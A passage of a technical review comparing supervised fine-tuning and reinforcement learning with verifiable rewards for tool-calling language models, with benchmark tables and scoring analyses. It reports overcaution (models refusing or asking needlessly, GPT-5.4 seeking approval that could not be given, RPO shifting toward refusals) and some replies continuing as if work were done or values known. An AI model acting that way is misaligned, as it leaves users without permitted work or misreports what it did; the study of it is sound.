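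xLAM-2-8b, an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model specialised for tool calling, had an overall accuracy of 71.8% on the four categories. It passed 65.5% of the conversations with a missing parameter but asked the expected question in only 19.5%. At least 46% of all missing-parameter conversations therefore passed without the model ever asking a question that the researchers' method recognised. When a function was missing, the model passed 73.5% of the conversations and refused in 10.0%. Counting only replies on the turn with the missing information lowers recall to 15.5% for questions and 4.5% for refusals. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, asked in 84.0% of the conversations with a missing parameter but passed only 36.0%.

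Zhao and colleagues cite the work behind xLAM-2 and Hammer as examples of SFT. Hammer's 7-billion-parameter model asked in 0.5% of the conversations. The study can't attribute these models' low rates of asking to SFT, because it had no RLVR models trained on the same data, and Zhao and colleagues say that their method can't identify which stage of training is responsible. xLAM-2-8b did ask questions on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations. It asked in all 36 tasks where the user withheld information until asked, although it completed only three of them.

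Under gold action recall, a question counts wherever it appears in the conversation, so a model that asked a question on every turn would score 100% on the missing parameter category.

### Scoring matched pairs

Liu and Han's alternative penalises needless questions and rash calls equally. BFCL creates its conversations with missing information by removing one item from complete ones, so each request appears in two versions. In the example above, one version names Apple and the other doesn't, and the model should place the order only in the first.

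The researchers count the model as acting if it attempts a call that would change the environment, such as placing an order. Checking the account balance doesn't count. Then

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{act} \mid \text{complete}) + P(\text{hold back} \mid \text{incomplete})\Big)$$

There were 223 usable pairs, each with a complete request and an incomplete one. GPT-5.4 acted on 186 of the complete requests (83.4%) and held back on 174 of the incomplete ones (78.0%). Its decision accuracy is the mean of these two rates, 80.7%. A model that always acted would score 100% on the complete requests and 0% on the incomplete ones, for a mean of 50%. A model that always asked would also score 50%, and one that acted at random would score about 50%, however often it acted.

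The official score in the table is the accuracy on the same 223 conversations with missing information. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
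| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first of the seven models on decision accuracy and sixth on the official score. Its lead is uncertain because its 95% interval, 77.3% to 84.1%, overlaps with those of the next five models. The models differ mainly in how often they hold back from calling a tool, and GPT-5.4 does this most. But it is sometimes too cautious, and on some complete requests it asked for approval that the scripted user could never give.

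The most useful result for judging training methods comes from changing only the prompt. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act immediately and not to ask questions, it acted on 97.8% of the complete requests but held back on only 65.9% of the incomplete ones. Its decision accuracy hardly changed, at 81.8%, but its official score rose by 13.5 and 16.0 percentage points on the two categories with missing information. In about 55% of the conversations that went from failing to passing, GPT-5.4 under the original prompt had asked its question, received the answer, and then stopped making calls on a later turn. Telling gemma-4-31B-it to ask before guessing raised its decision accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0% without a detectable gain in its official score.

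Training could have the same effect as the first instruction. If RLVR made a model more persistent, its official score on these categories could rise substantially even if the model got no better at recognising an incomplete request.

The two studies' results for GPT-5.4 differ partly because they count different things. Zhao and colleagues recorded the expected question in 44.0% of its conversations with a missing parameter, while Liu and Han found that it attempted to change the environment on 11.4% of the turns where a value was missing. Liu and Han count a model as holding back if it only looks something up, even if it doesn't ask for the missing value. Zhao and colleagues also label a reply as a refusal if it contains both refusal and question phrases, so "I can't place the order without a ticker symbol. Which stock do you want?" may not have counted as a question.

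A reply counted as holding back from a call can also be empty or vague, as can happen with the checkers in RLVR. Liu and Han had a language model read the replies and found that 86.5% asked for the missing value or reported the missing tool. About 5% continued in prose as if the work were done or the value were known.

Their measure also leaves out 134 pairs whose missing information was needed only for a lookup or a login. "Get the weather" and "Get weather for San Francisco" would be such a pair, because looking up a forecast changes nothing in the environment. A single-turn test could still use this pair by counting any call to the weather tool as acting.

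### What a comparison of SFT and RLVR has to report

We can see what a test can detect by working out how a model would score if it gave the same kind of response to every request. The figures below are these scores, calculated from the design of each test.

| Measure | Always calls | Always asks | Always refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL irrelevance accuracy | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| *When2Call* accuracy | 35% | 29% | 35% |
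| SimpleToolHalluBench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gold action recall, missing parameter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision accuracy on matched pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that only ever asked or refused would get a perfect score on three of the five measures. A comparison of SFT and RLVR therefore has to report both over-calling and under-calling. Over-calling includes calls with invented values, calls to unsuitable tools and unnecessary calls. Under-calling includes needless questions, needless refusals and made-up answers to requests that a tool could have handled.

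An evaluation also has to report each action class separately, because an average can hide where a model got worse. After one round of SFT, Kovalenko and Redchych's model correctly handled 157 single-turn BFCL requests that it had previously got wrong, but failed on 272 that it had got right. In half of those 272, the model called a tool when none fitted.

Matched pairs are the best way to tell better judgement from a general shift toward calling or asking. For refusals, each pair would present the same request with and without the right tool. Some pairs should replace the tool with a related but unsuitable one, since Kovalenko and Redchych's model needed separate training examples for that case. Confirmation should be counted separately. τ²-Bench's written policy requires the user's consent before every change to the database, but its scoring doesn't include this requirement. Zhao and colleagues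 found that Qwen3-14B obtained consent for only 28.8% of its changes in the airline tasks, while 36.4% of them were in conversations that passed.

A test of generalisation must use tools that are absent from both models' training data, and its requests should come from a different source. *When2Call* only partly meets this standard. Its training and test questions come from different collections of tools, but the same language model wrote the incomplete and unanswerable requests in both, using the same instructions. A model trained on these requests could learn to recognise how that language model leaves out a value and still do poorly with real users.

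Small differences need caution too. Even with 223 pairs, the interval around GPT-5.4's decision accuracy is almost seven percentage points wide, and it doesn't include the variation between training runs. The scoring programs also make mistakes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL, and disagreed with the official result on 18.5% of them. On one benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, 23 repeated evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. A difference of two or three points between SFT and RLVR on such a test could easily be noise.

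## Experiments that train both ways on the same data

The most direct way to compare SFT with RLVR is to train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with each method. A fair experiment would also tune both runs equally well, give them similar amounts of computation, and test the models on tools that neither has seen. None of the experiments below does all of this. RLVR usually scores higher, by anywhere from half a percentage point to more than twenty, and much of the variation depends on how badly the SFT run went.

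### Four models and 4,000 examples

For *ToolRL*, Qian and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.2 model on 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, a quarter from the Salesforce data, and a quarter from Hammer, whose data has masked names. They split longer conversations into single steps, so the models learned one response at a time. The GRPO checker used only the reference calls. The SFT examples also contained reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so if anything the SFT models had more to learn from.

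The table gives overall accuracy in percent on BFCL and API-Bank.

| Model | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, SFT | BFCL, GRPO | API-Bank, untrained | API-Bank, SFT | API-Bank, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 | 30.65 | 47.07 | 63.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 | 51.59 | 50.92 | 67.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 | 62.48 | 47.07 | 64.66 |
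| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 | 40.54 | 43.89 | 59.13 |

GRPO beat SFT in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, the Llama model scored practically the same on BFCL with either method. Qian and colleagues suggest that Llama adapts less well to GRPO, although it scored 15 points higher with GRPO than with SFT on API-Bank.

The models also answered questions from Bamboogle, which require combining several facts. They had a web search tool, and only the final answer counted. None of the training examples were of this kind. GRPO again did better than SFT on all four models, from 52.0% against 48.8% for Llama to 72.0% against 30.4% for the largest Qwen model.

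These results don't hold for every reinforcement learning algorithm. With PPO and the same reward, the two larger Qwen models scored higher on BFCL than their SFT versions, but the smallest Qwen model (38.32%) and the Llama model (42.98%) scored lower than theirs.

### Did GRPO teach the models to hold back?

GRPO beat SFT on two models and did worse on two others in BFCL's irrelevance category, where no tool fits the request and any reply without a tool call passes.

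| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.49 | 71.34 | 56.44 | 18.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 56.01 | 75.12 | 84.85 | 73.87 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.66 | 72.32 | 76.68 | 52.92 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66.07 | 78.25 | 62.23 | 31.94 |

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model has the second-highest score in the table, but probably not because of good judgement. It got only 16% of BFCL's synthetic call requests right, so it may have failed to write valid calls. PPO did worse than SFT on every model, and the smallest model almost always made a call after PPO training.

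The next table averages each model's scores on BFCL's irrelevance and relevance categories, to separate poor judgement from a general shift toward calling tools. The averages are calculated here from the published scores.

| Model | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.0 | 78.3 |

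On this measure, GRPO was better on the two larger Qwen models and about level with SFT on the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model. Those last two therefore seem to have shifted toward calling tools, without becoming much better or worse at recognising when a tool fits. The evidence is weak because the relevance scores move in steps of about 5.6 points, which implies only about 18 requests, so a single request changes an average by almost three points.

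Qian and colleagues present the irrelevance results as generalisation to a goal absent from training. This is doubtful, because they also say that ToolACE, the source of half their examples, teaches a model when to call a tool and when to respond directly.

Qian and colleagues give two examples of good behaviour from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after GRPO. When a user wanted a cinema ticket in San Jose for 11 pm but named no film, the model asked for the film and the date. When a user asked for the slope of a line perpendicular to y = 3x + 2 and the available tool only found critical points, the model answered −1/3 without calling it. However, Qian and colleagues don't report how often the model asked when it should have, or whether the SFT version would have done the same.

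### A weak SFT baseline

SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 5 points on BFCL, 15 on API-Bank and 39 on Bamboogle. On API-Bank, the model trained with GRPO scored 17.6 points higher than the one trained with SFT but only 2.2 points higher than the original model, so most of GRPO's lead over SFT came from the drop that SFT caused.

Qian and colleagues also separately trained each model by SFT on 400 other examples from the same sources. All four models scored higher on API-Bank after SFT on these 400 examples than after SFT on 4,000. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training data and handles new requests less well. A lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data might have prevented it. The researchers list the learning rate, batch size and number of passes for GRPO and PPO but not for SFT, so it is hard to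 know how much they tuned the SFT runs.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results from SFT in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. They also trained a Qwen2.5 model, apparently the 7-billion-parameter one, on tool calls with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows percent accuracy on BFCL's synthetic call requests.

| Study | SFT with reasoning | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qian and colleagues | 45.15 | 86.17 |
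| Zhang and colleagues | 87.54 | 88.23 |

The two GRPO scores differ by about two points, and the two SFT scores by 42. The studies used different examples and prompts, which could explain some of these differences. But the comparison shows that SFT can work well on this kind of data, and that the large gap between the two methods in *ToolRL* is mostly due to one SFT run that failed. The GRPO result looks more dependable because Feng and colleagues repeated it with the same 4,000 examples when they tested *ToolSample*, and got 56.96% on BFCL compared with the original 58.38%.

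The published SFT results may also contain a mistake. In the runs on 400 examples, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models have identical scores on six of BFCL's seven measures, including 34.08% overall and 8.11% on irrelevance. That many matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence. The shared scores probably belong to the larger model. After further GRPO training from these runs, the larger model scored 14.19% on irrelevance and the smaller one 71.76%, so the smaller one is unlikely to have started at 8.11%. A mistake here wouldn't affect the main comparison, which uses the runs on 4,000 examples.

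### A smaller gap on requests that need a call

Zhang and colleagues compared the training methods on 5,518 single-turn examples from ToolACE. The table gives average BFCL accuracy in percent after training on half or all of the examples.

| Training | Half the examples | All the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on calls only | 81.02 | 81.47 |
| SFT on reasoning and calls | 81.50 | 82.71 |
| RLVR | 83.01 | 83.24 |
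| SFT on one half, then RLVR on the other | – | 83.17 |

RLVR finished 1.77 points ahead of SFT on calls alone and 0.53 points ahead of SFT with reasoning. The smaller lead could be noise. When the researchers doubled the data for RLVR, its accuracy on BFCL's user-contributed requests fell from 78.90% to 78.24%, a drop of 0.66 points, which is larger than that lead. The evaluation setup can change scores even more. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 76.95% in one of the paper's comparisons and 67.54% in another.

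RLVR used the examples more efficiently, scoring higher with half of them than SFT did with all of them. But going from half the examples to all of them raised the score of SFT with reasoning by 1.21 points and that of RLVR by only 0.23, so SFT might catch up with more labeled data.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly, searching over five settings for RLVR, including the learning rate and the number of rollouts, but reporting no such search for SFT. On the other hand, their filter for correct calls gave SFT clean traces to copy and may have removed the harder requests, where RLVR might have had more to add.

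The experiment measures how accurately a model writes calls when it has no other option, because the training examples, the checker and the test all require a call. It doesn't test the choice between calling, asking and refusing. The prompt's instructions on this choice conflict, because the model must point out when no tool fits or when a required value is missing, but must also include a call in every reply.

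### Comparisons across papers

Zhang and colleagues also compare their models with tool-calling models that other teams trained by SFT. After RLVR on the Salesforce data alone, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 82.01% on BFCL, against 75.65% for Salesforce's xLAM 8B, but the two started from different base models. Llama 3.1 8B trained with their method averaged 82.15%, slightly below the 82.57% of ToolACE-8B, one of the SFT models that their Qwen version outscores.

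*Tool-R0* (2026) raises the same objection, that published comparisons mix up the effects of the base model, the data and the training method. It describes retraining three SFT systems and *ToolRL* from the same base model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but each system kept its own data. *ToolRL* has 4,000 examples, while the augmented dataset for Hammer has around 210,000.

Training sets differ as much in their mix of examples with and without tool calls as they do in size. Among the training sets in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), the share of examples without a call ranges from 0% to 73.3%. An SFT model trained only on calls and an RLVR model trained on a mixture would differ in how often they decline to call a tool, regardless of which method was better.

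A training set may include requests where the model shouldn't call a tool, yet lack important ones. The cleaned data that Kovalenko and Redchych used had no requests where a tool looked suitable but wasn't. RLVR on the same requests would have had the same gap, because a checker can reward a model for rejecting such a tool only if the training data includes requests of this kind.

SFT can also produce only small gains when the examples directly target the decision whether to call a tool. Sun and colleagues used SFT to train three models on 900 examples, labeled by whether each model needed a tool. Accuracy rose by 2–3%, but they concluded that SFT had not effectively taught the models when a call was necessary. They compared SFT with a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, so the experiment doesn't show whether RLVR would have done better with the same labels.

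### SFT followed by RLVR

Developers often run SFT before RLVR as a warm-up. Qian and colleagues tested warm-ups on 400 and 4,000 examples. Each cell gives overall BFCL accuracy followed by the irrelevance score, both in percent.

| Model | GRPO alone | SFT on 400, then GRPO | SFT on 4,000, then GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46.20 / 56.44 | 40.93 / 58.63 | 42.63 / 67.98 |
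| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 52.98 / 84.85 | 46.42 / 71.76 | 47.82 / 76.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.38 / 76.68 | 39.25 / 14.19 | 35.18 / 67.12 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.10 / 62.23 | 42.54 / 65.80 | 45.50 / 78.85 |

The warm-up lowered overall benchmark accuracy in seven of the eight cases, even though the models that had it earned higher rewards during training. But on the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model, where GRPO alone had lower irrelevance scores than SFT, the longer warm-up recovered most or all of the difference. For Llama, SFT on 4,000 examples followed by GRPO was better than GRPO alone on both overall accuracy and irrelevance.

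GRPO seems to preserve much of a model's initial tendency to call tools. After SFT on 400 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always made a call even when no tool fitted, and GRPO barely changed this, probably because so few rollouts contained no call. A poor SFT warm-up can therefore be worse than none. These SFT runs had problems, so the table may understate how much a good warm-up can help.

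Zhang and colleagues found that SFT on half the examples followed by RLVR on the other half scored 83.17%, almost the same as the 83.24% for RLVR on all the examples. They held the total number of examples constant, whereas a developer could use every example in both stages.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to answer questions with chemistry tools and found a clear benefit from the warm-up. Each question needs two to six calls, and a later call often uses the result of an earlier one. For example, the model might look up a compound's identifier and then use it to find the molecular weight. The SFT run made three passes over 1,394 examples. The RLVR run used GRPO with five rollouts per question on 1,566 questions, and the model called the real tools during training.

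Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for choosing the right tools and then the share of the 200 test questions answered correctly, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | RLVR | SFT, then RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85.62 / 54.0 | 93.54 / 65.5 | 92.11 / 60.0 | 95.76 / 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.25 / 24.5 | 94.75 / 69.5 | 94.47 / 62.5 | 95.93 / 64.0 |
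| Qwen3, 4 billion | 80.21 / 53.0 | 93.41 / 65.5 | 84.45 / 57.0 | 95.68 / 68.0 |

SFT alone beat RLVR alone on both measures for every model. SFT followed by RLVR gave the best tool choice, but on the Llama model its share of correct answers was 5.5 percentage points (11 questions) lower than with SFT alone.

The answer scores favour SFT because its examples ended with a complete answer to the user, while the RLVR checker evaluated only the calls. The tool scores are a fairer comparison, and on those RLVR's main weakness was leaving out calls. After RLVR alone, 93.10% of the Qwen3 model's calls were to the right tools, but it made only 77.27% of the calls it needed. SFT raised the second figure to 93.48%.

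Dariani and colleagues credit RLVR with one skill that SFT could not have taught, which is correcting a failed call. In one rollout, the model misspelled a parameter name, read the error message and repeated the call with the correct name. The reference answers contain only successful calls, so SFT had no examples of such corrections to train on. However, the untrained model might already have been able to do this, and the researchers give an example without reporting how often it happened.

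The chemistry questions always need tools, so this study doesn't test the choice between calling and asking either. Its training and test questions also use the same 55 tools, so SFT never had to handle an unfamiliar one. SFT did best here and worst in *ToolRL*, where the test came from different collections. Better generalisation by RLVR could explain this, but so could differences in the studies' tasks, models and tuning. A more useful experiment would test the same trained models on both familiar and unfamiliar tools.

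### Other ways to start

A developer can also make useful rollouts more common by putting worked examples in the prompt. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this instead of SFT in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*. They included several examples of how to call a tool in the rollout prompts, then gradually removed the examples during training until the model could work without them.

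The same method might help a model that rarely asks questions. For example, if it asks for a missing city 1% of the time and examples in the prompt raise this to 20% (invented figures), the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one question would rise from 8% to 83%. GRPO could then reinforce the question without anyone choosing its wording. Ye and colleagues worked with tools such as web search and Python, so it is unknown whether this would teach a model to ask.

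Reinforcement learning without any warm-up can also make a model stop using tools. *ImagineAgent* (2026) reports that tool calls became steadily rarer during direct reinforcement learning in preliminary experiments on image understanding, but gives no figures for the decline. The researchers think this happened because the tools' outputs were too unlike the data from the model's original training. They then added SFT before the reinforcement learning.

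### Very small models

SFT and RLVR both have difficulties with very small models. Zhang and colleagues found that RLVR only slightly helped Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but helped larger ones much more. Ni, Pu and colleagues (*STAR*, 2026) ran a more detailed comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, using a collection of roughly 128,000 examples. They trained each version three times, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

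They tested the models on BFCL and on ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark. ACEBench uses a Python-like syntax for calls, while the training data used JSON. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three runs.

| Training | BFCL | ACEBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.33 | 27.20 |
| SFT on the original answers | 44.19 | 2.03 |
| SFT on a larger model's reasoning and answers | 47.14 | 30.17 |
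| RLVR | 49.56 | 40.63 |
| SFT with reasoning, then RLVR | 50.30 | 38.35 |
| Distillation, then RLVR | 51.80 | 52.11 |

SFT on the original answers ruined the model's performance on ACEBench, apparently because the model kept writing JSON when the prompt required a different format. Adding the larger model's reasoning prevented this. RLVR outperformed SFT with reasoning by 2.4 points on BFCL and 10.5 points on ACEBench. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviations across the three runs were at most 0.2 points on BFCL and 1.3 on ACEBench.

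This is some of the better evidence that RLVR generalises further than SFT, because Ni and colleagues ran the same trained models on both tests and the gap was wider on the less familiar one. But much of what was unfamiliar was the format of the call. They don't give separate scores for requests that no tool fits, so their results can't show whether the model's decisions about whether to call a tool generalised too.

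In the warm-up for the last row, the small model was trained to match the larger model's probabilities for its 100 most likely tokens at each position, rather than a single target token as in SFT. If the larger model gave "Which" a probability of 60% and "What" 30%, the small model learned to assign probability to both. A penalty also discouraged it from favouring tokens outside those 100. The resulting model produced more varied responses, which gave RLVR a wider range to reinforce.

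The model warmed up with ordinary SFT before RLVR did slightly better on BFCL than the model trained with RLVR alone, and slightly worse on ACEBench. The model warmed up with distillation did better on both. The mixed results for SFT followed by RLVR may therefore depend on how narrowly the warm-up teaches the model to respond.

### Computation and cost

RLVR used far more computation than SFT in the main comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report five rollouts per request and seven passes through the data, so their model trained on 35 responses per example. If SFT makes three passes, as in the chemistry study, and the token counts are the same as in the earlier GRPO example, RLVR takes about 17 times as much computation as SFT with reasoning. For Qian and colleagues, who used four rollouts and 15 passes, the ratio is about 23.

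A fairer comparison would give SFT a computing budget similar to RLVR's and use it to generate and check more examples, rather than to train longer on the same answers, which encourages overfitting. This would test whether RLVR keeps its small lead in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*.

The price difference can be much larger when a developer pays a company to do the training. *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, by Jesson for TensorZero, which makes software for running fine-tuning jobs, compared OpenAI's two fine-tuning services. At the time, OpenAI charged $100 per hour of reinforcement fine-tuning.

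On a task of finding names of people and places in text, training on ten examples cost $65.07 with reinforcement learning and $0.09 with SFT. SFT on all 127 examples cost $0.41 and gave better results than reinforcement learning on ten. On command-line coding tasks, reinforcement learning improved the model and SFT on the same data made it worse, but the reinforcement learning run cost $168.57, compared with $0.70 for SFT.

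The customer-service task is the closest to choosing between calling a tool and asking the user, because the assistant had to look up orders, ask for missing details and get the customer's consent before changing anything. Reinforcement learning on two conversations cost $201.85 and made the model worse, while SFT did better. Jesson estimates that training on all 332 conversations would have cost $10,591.

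These results are weak evidence about RLVR. A language model graded the responses, so the rewards were not verifiable in the usual sense. The two methods also started from different models, o4-mini for reinforcement learning and GPT-4.1 mini for SFT. Two conversations are also very little data. The high price prevented Jesson from trying other settings, so the poor result on customer service could be due to the grader or the configuration.

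## Experiments that reward asking and refusing

In most of those comparisons, nearly every training request needed a tool call, so they could not test how well either method teaches a model to ask or refuse. Other experiments include questions and refusals in the training data and reward the model for choosing them. This training changed the models' choices a great deal, but models that improved at one type of action often made new errors in another.

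### The AWS run

For its April 2026 tutorial, AWS had an AI coding tool write 1,500 training examples for five tools (weather, flights, translation, currency conversion and statistics), aiming for 60% calls, 25% questions and 15% refusals. AWS then trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO, using eight rollouts per request and three passes through the data. Training took about 40 minutes. The mean reward rose from about 0.28 to between 0.65 and 0.68 over 30 steps, mostly in the first ten, when the model was still learning the basic format of a call.

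The test had 300 new examples of the same three behaviours and included tools absent from training, such as ones for finding restaurants and looking up stock prices. The mean reward rose from 0.35 to 0.55, and AWS concludes that the model learned general patterns rather than memorising its training set. This gain is about half the gain on the training requests, so the improvement seems to have carried over only in part. The test requests were probably not harder, since the untrained model scored higher on them than on the training requests.

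AWS doesn't report separate scores for calls, questions and refusals, and very different models could average 0.55. If the test had the same mix of requests as the training data, the earlier figure of 0.40 for a model that never calls a tool would apply too. A model that always asked or refused correctly when it should would then need to average only 0.25 on the requests that required a call to reach 0.55. A model that called a tool every time could also reach 0.55 by averaging 0.92 on those requests and scoring zero on the others.

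The share of responses that matched the reference character for character rose from 11% to 21%. Free prose rarely matches a reference exactly, so most of these responses were probably calls. If all of them were calls, they contributed 0.21 to the mean reward, which leaves at most 0.34 of the possible 0.40 for questions and refusals. Under these assumptions, the trained model still made a call on at least 15% of the requests where it should have asked or refused.

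The test also included harmful requests, such as creating malware, to see whether safe behaviour generalised to new threats. The reward cannot measure this, because a reply containing the malware would receive the same reward as a refusal.

### Learning from a right and a wrong answer

Ross and colleagues built training data to go with *When2Call*. They trained a baseline by SFT on public tool-calling data, and a second model by SFT on that data plus the *When2Call* examples. They made a third by training the baseline further on *When2Call* data with *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one right and one wrong.

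The best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If $y^+$ is the right response and $y^-$ the wrong one, its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. For "Get the weather", $y^+$ could be "Which city?" and $y^-$ a call for New York. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the call, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$.

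Ross and colleagues used a variant called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). Neither variant is RLVR, because the model doesn't generate responses during training and no checker scores them. Another language model had written most of the wrong answers in advance. The experiment can therefore show whether contrasting a right answer with a wrong one helps, but not whether a model benefits from learning from its own attempts.

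The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All figures except F1 are percentages, and the last three rows are calculated from the published counts of each choice.

| Measure | Baseline SFT | SFT with *When2Call* | Baseline SFT, then RPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When2Call* F1 | 31.9 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| BFCL call accuracy | 62.2 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| BFCL irrelevance accuracy | 36.3 | 61.0 | 78.1 |
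| Tool hallucination rate (lower is better) | 19 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Chose a call when a call was right | 97.4 | 88.3 | 76.6 |
| Chose a question when a question was right | 27.1 | 70.8 | 64.1 |
| Chose a refusal when a refusal was right | 16.8 | 40.2 | 65.6 |

SFT on the new data taught the model a lot about when not to call a tool, but its call accuracy on BFCL fell by 4.7 points. Ross and colleagues say SFT made their models slightly too conservative. RPO raised the F1 score further without lowering BFCL call accuracy.

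The last three rows show that RPO's whole advantage over SFT on *When2Call* comes from refusals, and that it did worse on both calls and questions. When the correct response was a call, the RPO model selected a refusal 138 times, against 9 times for the SFT model. When the correct response was a question, the counts were 107 and 14. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a general shift toward refusing.

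BFCL call accuracy may have held up despite this shift because both responses were calls in half of the preference pairs. The wrong call in each of these pairs lacked a required parameter, had an incorrect value, or left out one of several needed calls, so the model learned to write calls accurately as well as to choose between action classes. RPO's lead in F1 depended on how *When2Call* scored choices. It grew from 3 points to 9 (66.1 against 57.1) when the models wrote their own replies and GPT-4-Turbo classified them.

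AWS's *Improve your agent’s tool-calling accuracy with SFT and DPO on Amazon SageMaker* trains three smaller models on the same data, first with SFT and then with DPO. Accuracy on *When2Call* is in percent.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 47.64 | 56.10 | 62.02 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 41.57 | 60.43 | 71.06 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46.50 | 53.41 | 62.67 |

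DPO added between 6 and 11 points. But it also gave each model ten more passes over new examples, and AWS did not train a comparison model with the same amount of extra SFT. When Kovalenko and Redchych made that comparison on office tasks, the methods that used wrong answers did no better than plain SFT. Training models to contrast right and wrong answers is therefore promising but unproven. AWS also doesn't report whether its models got worse at writing tool calls, as Ross and colleagues' model did after SFT.

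### GRPO on the same questions

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with RLVR on the *When2Call* training data. The model writes its reasoning, then a label for the action it has chosen, and then the reply. A program can check the label. They made one pass through the data with four rollouts per request.

In the plain GRPO version, the reward is the sum of three scores, for format, agreement with the reference answer, and action class. The right class earns 3 points, and most wrong classes earn 1. Confusing a call with a direct answer, or a question with a refusal, earns 2.

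This partial credit can reward a made-up answer more than a needless question. If the user writes "Get weather for San Francisco" and the model replies "18 degrees and sunny" without calling a tool, it earns 2 points for the class, while a needless question earns 1. In a group with no tool calls, GRPO would tend to reinforce the made-up forecast.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the reward to account for the model's confidence, a method they call TRUST. The table compares both trained models with the original, with all figures in percentages. ToolSandbox is a benchmark of simulated conversations with tools, and its "insufficient information" category tests whether a model refrains from acting when it lacks something it needs.

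| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | TRUST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When2Call* accuracy | 69.36 | 72.46 | 80.83 |
| Tool hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.47 | 5.73 | 17.83 |
| False direct answers (lower is better) | 17.11 | 24.76 | 5.07 |
| BFCL synthetic call requests | 38.02 | 86.33 | 89.23 |
| BFCL irrelevance | 79.23 | 82.38 | 84.84 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 52.00 | 22.75 | 49.62 |
| ToolSandbox overall | 52.89 | 39.37 | 56.35 |
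| ToolSandbox insufficient information | 90.82 | 95.98 | 94.44 |

After training with plain GRPO, the model almost never called tools it didn't have, but it made up more answers. The partial credit for direct answers may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with TRUST, which gives the same partial credit, made up the fewest answers.

GRPO also lowered multi-turn accuracy on BFCL, from 63.5% to 31.0% in conversations where nothing was missing and from 35.0% to 25.0% where the user left out a parameter. Zhou and colleagues think that GRPO made the model too reluctant to call tools. The ToolSandbox results fit this, since the model got better at holding back when information was missing but worse at the tasks overall. Another possible cause is that the training data consisted of single decisions, so the model never practised continuing a task after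 its first reply. Single-turn calls improved sharply, but the untrained model scored only 38%, so part of the gain probably came from learning to write valid calls.

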